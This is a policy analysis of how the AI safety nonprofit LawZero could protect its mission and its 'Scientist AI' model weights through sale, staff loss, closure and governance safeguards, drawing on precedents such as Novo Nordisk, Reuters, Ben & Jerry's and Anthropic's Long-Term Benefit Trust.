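LawZero can't simply turn its memberships into shares, so a conversion would probably mean selling or transferring its assets to a new company. The rule on qualified donees wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only the assets left when a nonprofit closes. LawZero could sell the model at a fair price, keep the money and continue as a grant-making charity.

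Nonprofit health insurers in the United States did much the same in the 1990s. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and argued that it owed charity nothing because it hadn't formally converted to a for-profit. After pressure from regulators and consumer groups, it converted in 1996 and gave more than US$3 billion to two new health foundations.

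The asset lock worked here, since the public got the value of an institution that tax exemptions had helped to build. But the foundations didn't control the insurer. That was tolerable in health care, where a foundation can pay for clinics that help the same people. LawZero, though, couldn't use the proceeds of a sale to make the buyer keep Scientist AI non-agentic. The OpenAI Foundation kept special voting rights in 2025 for a similar reason.

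Regulators sometimes blocked these conversions. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected the sale of the insurer CareFirst to WellPoint for about US$1.4 billion, partly because the price was too low and executives stood to receive large bonuses. No Canadian official appears to have a comparable duty to decide whether a nonprofit may sell an AI model. The federal government can review a foreign purchase and block it on national security grounds, but it would be protecting Canada's security, not LawZero's mission. That review wouldn't apply to a Canadian buyer.

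Bengio co-founded Element AI, a Montréal AI company, in 2016. The American software company ServiceNow bought it in 2020 for US$230 million, according to SiliconANGLE. Investors, including the Québec government, had put in more than that, roughly US$257 million. ServiceNow kept many of the researchers for its own products and wound down most of Element AI's work for customers. While this was a disappointing but normal result for a start-up, a similar sale of LawZero could leave its customers without a guardrail.

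A buyer might promise to let the Scientist AI team run itself. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years trying to get a legal guarantee of this kind. Its founders wanted a structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. Google did not need to agree because it already owned DeepMind's technology and paid for its work. It later merged DeepMind with its other main AI group. LawZero would have to get any right to independence before a sale, while it could still refuse to sell.

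### If the staff leave

A company may not need to buy LawZero to get most of what it wants. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about US$650 million, mostly for a licence to its models. Inflection continued as a much smaller business with a different plan. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority later decided that hiring the team together with its know-how counted as a merger, but allowed the deal.

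Other companies have copied this arrangement. In July 2025 Google paid about US$2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Another start-up bought the rest of Windsurf within days. That December, Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay about US$20 billion for a licence from the chip company Groq and hired its founder.

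LawZero's staff could leave for another employer without approval from any member or minister. Their contracts can forbid them to take files or reveal secrets, but Québec law allows limits on their next job only if the limits are reasonable in time, place and type of work. Because LawZero has already published much of its theory, the new employer might not want a licence. It could hire the people who know which experiments failed and train its own model.

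The board would then own the weights but have nobody to improve them. If the team's new employer offered C$100 million for a licence, the directors might reasonably fear that the offer would be much lower in a year. They should still refuse unless the licence forbids agents and further training on outcomes, and someone is able to check compliance. Otherwise the company would have both the team and a model it could change.

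LawZero could remain registered for years after it stopped operating. Corporations Canada, the federal registry, can eventually dissolve a nonprofit that stops operating, stops filing documents or has no directors, after giving it 120 days to object. Any property the nonprofit still owns generally passes to the federal government, which might not know that a copy of Scientist AI was stored in a rented data centre.

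A former employee, a creditor or someone with a contract can apply to revive a dissolved corporation, which then gets back most of its old rights. Reviving LawZero could help someone recover a lost model for safekeeping, but it could also put the weights back under LawZero's name after everyone who understood the risks had left.

### If Bengio leaves

Bengio's departure wouldn't close LawZero or change who owned the models, but it would make a closure, merger or conversion more likely, since many funders and researchers came because of him. He is 62, and he could leave because of illness or for a government job as easily as he could retire.

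LawZero doesn't appear to have published a succession plan. Sam Ramadori could keep running the organisation, so the scientific director would be harder to replace. A successor would need to know which parts of the safety case are well supported and which are still guesses, and to explain this to a board that might have no AI researcher left.

LawZero could prepare for Bengio's departure by having a deputy run the research for a few months while he is away. It could also ask funders to promise at least a year of support after he leaves, so the board wouldn't have to choose his successor and look for new funding at the same time.

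### Why asset locks suit buildings better than models

A charity can keep a clinic in charitable use more easily than an AI model. The clinic's building stays where it is, a public register shows who owns it, and a court can give it back after an improper sale. If a company copies Scientist AI and then returns the original, LawZero has recovered very little, because other copies may survive.

Models also lose value much faster than buildings. A buyer that had the data and the methods wouldn't pay much more for a model than the cost of training an equally good one. If a model cost $C$ to train and that cost falls by a factor of $a$ each year, then after $t$ years the cost of replacing the model is

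$$V(t)=\frac{C}{a^t}.$$

LawZero might be able to afford a US$29 million final training run from its government money. If training costs fall fourfold each year, the rate used earlier, an equally good model would cost US$3.6 million to train after an 18-month liquidation and about US$450,000 after three years. A trustee would therefore want to sell quickly, but a careful search for a safe recipient takes time.

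The danger from an old copy of Scientist AI doesn't necessarily fall as fast as its price. Once equally capable models are freely available, the copy gives most people little new power. But if an organization such as a bank still relies on the model as a guardrail, a copy could help someone attack that organization, even if the copy would sell for almost nothing.

A charity that received Scientist AI would need security staff and people who understood how LawZero had trained it. People who understood the training could be harder to hire than doctors for a clinic, because most of them might already have left LawZero. An unprepared charity might store the weights insecurely or accept free help from an AI company that wanted a copy.

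### What a closure plan would contain

LawZero should choose a recipient for the model while it is still healthy. The recipient would have to be a qualified donee, agree in advance to take the model, and have no business selling agents. A Canadian university might be suitable if it had a secure computing centre and money for a small team. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body, would understand the model better, but giving it sole control would put Scientist AI under a single government. LawZero should also choose a second recipient, since the first might no longer be willing to take the model by the time LawZero closed.

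LawZero could transfer the model weights to a recipient that can't open them alone. It could encrypt the weights and split the key into five parts, with at least three needed to unlock them. A university could store the files while institutions in several countries held the parts. No single government could then open the model by itself or stop the others from opening it.

Deletion would be safer for some versions, especially one that LawZero had found to be dangerous. If LawZero encrypts all its own copies, destroying the key makes them useless at once, but licensees could still use any readable copies they hold. The directors would need to act early, because destroying a valuable model when LawZero was close to insolvency could look like cheating its creditors. Even in a solvent closure, deletion might conflict with the duty to give remaining property to qualified donees. A court can order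 the destruction of records, but it isn't clear that this power would cover model weights.

For the same reason, LawZero should never offer the weights as security for a loan. It could also give the chosen recipient a licence and a copy of the encrypted files now. Canadian insolvency law generally lets a licensee keep using intellectual property after the owner goes bankrupt, as long as the licensee keeps to the contract. A responsible institution would then have the model, though this wouldn't stop a trustee from selling another copy.

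Customers would need time to replace the guardrail. If LawZero kept 15 people for six months, at C$200,000 a year each, and continued running a million checks a day, salaries would cost C$1.5 million and computing about C$1.75 million. The total, about C$3.25 million, is less than three weeks of the hypothetical C$60 million a year from the two governments. LawZero would have to put the money in a separate trust well before any trouble, or creditors might be able to claim it.

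LawZero could publish its negative results, evaluation records and most of its data-preparation code immediately, since these would help other safety researchers more than attackers. A model's full weights should stay closed at least until customers have stopped using that version of the model and any guardrail derived from it, and until outside experts find that release would add little to what anyone can already download. If the experts can't agree by a fixed date, the safer default is to keep the weights closed.

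A plan gives little protection if the board can cancel it at its last meeting. LawZero could name the recipient in its articles, which it could change only with a members' vote, and write the storage and release rules into its agreements with Canada and Germany. Each government could then go to court if the directors ignored the rules, and LawZero would need the consent of both governments to change them.

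## Which safeguards have preserved a mission alongside outside money?

LawZero's board could cancel most of LawZero's promises unless someone outside the board had the power to stop it. Some companies have given that power to a foundation, a trust or the holder of a special share while still raising money from investors. These arrangements have often prevented a sale of the company. There is much less evidence that they keep a company to its purpose when doing so costs it money, as LawZero's purpose might.

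### Companies that foundations own

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk trades on the stock exchange, but a foundation controls it through a holding company. The foundation's A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public can buy. If shares with $k$ votes each make up a fraction $a$ of the capital, and every other share has one vote, their part of the total vote is

$$\frac{ka}{ka+1-a}.$$

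Novo's A shares make up about 24% of the capital but carry about 76% of the votes. The foundation would keep its majority until the A shares fell to one eleventh of the capital, so Novo could issue B shares until it had about 2.6 times as many shares as it has today.

The foundation used this control in late 2025, after Novo had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The company's chair and six other directors left because they disagreed with the foundation about how much of the board to replace, and the foundation's chair took over as company chair. This shows that the foundation's control is real, but the foundation used it to improve the business.

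Bosch, the German engineering group, separates money from votes more completely. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no votes. A separate trust company, whose partners include current and former Bosch executives, has about 93% of the votes and almost none of the capital. Bosch pays for growth out of profits and debt. Having owners who couldn't keep the profits for themselves didn't keep Bosch out of the diesel scandal, in which carmakers used software to cheat emissions tests. German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million in 2019 for its part.

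The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and gave it his shares in the Zeiss optics company. Its statute bars it from selling the company. Zeiss raises outside money through a listed medical subsidiary in which it keeps a majority. The ban has prevented a sale for over a century, but it couldn't stop the authorities in the Soviet zone of Germany from expropriating the original works in 1948.

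The Danish economist Steen Thomsen has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), which he wrote with three colleagues, found that those in Denmark changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. Supporters of the model often quote figures from this research that give foundation-owned companies about a 60% chance of surviving 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Thomsen's earlier study of Denmark's 300 largest companies found that the foundation-owned ones were roughly as profitable as the rest.

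The gap in survival probably overstates how much foundations help companies survive, because founders don't choose at random which companies to give them. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of ordinary companies reach the age of 20 and 10% reach 40. A company that has already reached 20 then has a 50% chance of reaching 40. If founders usually give away companies of about that age, most of the gap would appear even if the foundations did nothing. Comparing companies of similar size in the same industry doesn't fully solve this, since founders know things about their companies that don't appear in the accounts.

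A company can also survive without keeping its mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's mission is closely aligned with what investors want, while Bosch has no investors to satisfy. We can therefore learn little from either case about a laboratory that might have to turn down its most profitable product.

### Veto shares

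A founder who wants to keep a company can give an independent steward a single share with a veto. The share usually carries no right to profits, but the company can't be sold or change its purpose unless the steward agrees. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave such a share to the Purpose Foundation in 2018. Nobody has bought Ecosia since, but it has depended on Microsoft and Google for search results, and the veto doesn't protect it from either company.

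When Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it created a special share that let a group of trustees outvote everyone else if a single owner tried to gain control. No shareholder was supposed to hold more than 15%, but in 2008 the trustees let the Thomson family's company take over Reuters and own about 53% of the combined business. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that Reuters' principles of independence would mean nothing if it were too weak to continue. The trustees got Thomson to accept the same principles, and they still hold the special share.

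Their decision may well have been right. But a steward who believed Scientist AI needed more computing power to be safe could use the same reasoning to waive the veto when an investor most wanted it waived.

### Who can enforce a public benefit?

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or US$2 million worth, whichever is less.

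This threshold is low at Anthropic, which completed its listing in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives an offer price of US$83, at which about 24,000 shares would have been enough to sue over the balancing duty. But courts rarely overturn a decision by informed directors with no conflict of interest, and anyone harmed by the company's AI would have no right to sue over that duty. Shareholders can also drop the status by a simple majority unless the certificate requires more.

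The public benefit corporation form is most useful to directors who already want to protect the mission. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors could hardly have refused, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed whether he was the right one. Publicly traded examples, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and haven't had to give up nearly as much money for their missions as it might.

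### The theory of amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave the name "amoral drift" to the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a premium for a company it plans to run less responsibly. A shareholder who gains $b$ by selling, and who would pay $h$ to prevent the harm, will sell if

$$b > \pi h,$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that this shareholder's decision settles the outcome. If $b$ is US$50 and $\pi$ is one in a million, only somebody who would pay more than US$50 million to prevent the harm will refuse. Shareholders who care about the mission may therefore sell it anyway, and directors who know this will cut the commitments themselves to avoid a takeover.

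*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave large stakes to employees and computing suppliers. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any investor and can also cripple the company by leaving. On this account, Sam Altman's return as chief executive in 2023 was a victory for superstakeholders over a board that no shareholder could remove.

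The chapter isn't a definitive account of what happened inside OpenAI, and employees may have had other reasons to revolt. But the theory predicts that LawZero should drift from its mission less than OpenAI did, as long as LawZero's staff and suppliers own no part of its work.

### Can a mission's guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter give the best reply to this theory. They accept that guardians may give in to investors but argue that guardians can also do too much because they answer to nobody and have no reliable incentive to pursue the mission well.

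Their main case is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies created a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the social mission. For about 20 years they settled disputes in private. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

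Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where safety-minded researchers left to start rivals after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman. They also argue that one cautious company achieves little if its competitors take the business it turns down. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board.

Two cases are very few, and both could also be explained by the guardians having too little power for what they attempted. Ben & Jerry's directors controlled the brand but not operations or finances, so Unilever could work around them. OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't keep the staff. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, the reply exposes a danger for LawZero, since a steward who blocked a sensible change to the training method could make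 Scientist AI less safe. It also gives LawZero a strong reason not to sell shares, because having no investors would remove the worst of the conflict.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust is the closest existing test of both arguments. Its trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic, and can elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the company's certificate requires Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

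In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), lawyers who worked on the Trust's design explain that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority grows over time. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic hasn't shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The size of the required majority was still secret in October 2026, when *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article translated in Bilanz, described the Trust's terms as undisclosed.

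The listing documents seem to transfer the power to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads them as giving it to the founders and employees jointly. If so, outside investors have less power over the Trust, but the founders and employees own a great deal of stock. They are the group of concern in the theory of amoral drift.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the Trust about such a change, but the Trust had no veto. The Trust's appointees also couldn't have outvoted the other directors at the time, because the fourth appointee, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, didn't join until April. The Trust doesn't appear to have published a view on the decision.

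The trustees may have agreed with the change. They could reasonably have thought that a pause by one company would only let less careful ones pull ahead. But outsiders can't tell whether the trust agreed or was ignored, so the episode is weak evidence of either.

The months before the listing are more troubling. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May, and the Trust hadn't replaced him by 7 October. That left three of the Trust's directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust therefore lacked a working majority for most of the time Anthropic was preparing its listing and the special share that gives its founders their voting majority.

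Trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). LawZero had named him to its own board in January. Trustees who might later want a job at Anthropic have a reason not to annoy it. If Cuéllar is still a LawZero director, his conflict of interest is now much greater, and the federal rule on contracts would almost certainly cover him.

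### Testing the devices against five pressures

The ratings below are judgements from these few histories, not measurements.

| Pressure | Foundation ownership | Veto share | Public benefit corporation | Trust that elects directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant funder | Strong, if the company is profitable | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| A dominant supplier | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Staff departures | Partial | Weak | Weak | Weak |
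| A commercial partner | Partial | Strong against a sale | Partial | Partial |
| A board that changes its mind | Partial | Strong, if the steward holds firm | Weak | Partial |

A foundation with most of the votes can refuse a dominant funder's demands, and a profitable company can operate without the funder's money. LawZero has no profits, so it would get only the first of these protections. A veto share can block a sale but can't replace the funder, as Reuters found. A public benefit corporation's directors may resist the funder, but the funder can still attach conditions to the next payment. The Trust keeps investors from electing most of Anthropic's board. Google can still tie US$30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

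A contract with a dominant computing supplier changes neither a company's owner nor its purpose, so it usually triggers none of these protections. The Trust offers slightly more protection because it gets advance notice of some model transfers. Anthropic also limits suppliers more simply, by capping Amazon's stake at 12%.

None of these safeguards can make staff stay. Foundation ownership helps a little, since employees don't expect the company to be sold, and Thomsen's research group found that Danish foundation-owned companies keep their staff longer. Neither a veto share nor a public benefit purpose gives a board anything to offer people who want to leave. Anthropic's employees own valuable stock, so the trustees would be in a weak position if a dispute threatened its price.

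A steward with a veto can stop a commercial partner from buying the company, but the veto must also cover exclusive licences, or the partner could get the technology without buying the company. Foundations can also refuse a buyer, though they usually leave licences to managers. Directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse a buyer, but nobody outside the company can force them to. The Trust's directors could vote against a deal, while the trustees could only advise.

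**None of these safeguards fully protects a mission from a board that changes its mind.** A Danish foundation needs a public authority's permission to change its purpose, but its directors can still reinterpret a broad purpose. A steward can block a formal change, unless it comes to agree with the change. Public benefit status gives a board that has changed its mind more freedom. The Trust can replace directors, but it has been slow to fill its seats, and others may be able to overrule it.

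### A combination for LawZero

LawZero has no shares that could carry a veto, but it can get a similar effect through its membership and contracts. The suggestions below assume it is a federal nonprofit.

LawZero could start with 12 voting members, none of them directors. Scientific academies and universities in Canada could choose four, those in Germany another four, and those in other countries the last four. The members would need a small staff of their own, or they might be too busy to question the board's proposals.

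The articles could then require 75% of the votes for any change of purpose. If all 12 members voted, a change would need nine votes, and the four members from any one group could block it. The same majority should apply to changes in the conditions for membership, because a board could otherwise replace its opponents and then change the purpose. Members should also have to approve exclusive licences and any transfer of the weights. LawZero could reduce the risk that Fried and Reiter describe by letting the board tighten safety rules immediately and requiring outside approval only for loosening them.

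The agreement with Canada and Germany should protect LawZero from its funders as well as its board. It could bar either government from withholding money because LawZero refused to run a forecast or published an unwelcome result. An independent panel could decide whether LawZero had met its milestones. Each minister would give up some influence but gain protection against the other government and their own successors.

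Such a promise can't be complete, because Canadian funding agreements normally depend on Parliament approving the money each year. LawZero would therefore need a reserve. At the hypothetical C$60 million a year, a six-month reserve would be C$30 million, a tenth of the whole commitment.

LawZero could also publish important decisions within a month, with the reasons, the vote and any dissent. These would include changes to the training method, new licences and government requests it had refused. It could withhold security details for longer if the members agreed. If Anthropic's Trust had done this in February, outsiders would know whether it had objected. Directors might speak less frankly if they knew the public would read their reasons, so LawZero should publish decisions rather than transcripts.

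The costs below are rough guesses.

| Safeguard | Cost in time | Cost in money |
|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | Two to six months for each change that loosens a rule | C$100,000 a year for technical advice |
| Separate members | At least three weeks' notice before a vote | C$200,000 a year for meetings and staff |
| Protective funding agreement | Three to six months of extra negotiation, once | Legal fees, and C$30 million kept in reserve |
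| Published decisions | A week or two for each decision | C$300,000 a year for staff |

The running costs come to C$600,000 a year, about 1% of the hypothetical budget. The reserve is more expensive, because LawZero couldn't spend that money on chips while it was training its first large models. Delay could cost even more: if a supplier offered cheap computing in return for an exclusive licence and wanted an answer in two weeks, LawZero would lose the offer before its members could meet. The members could prevent some of these losses by approving acceptable contract terms in advance, so the board could sign an ordinary computing deal in a day.
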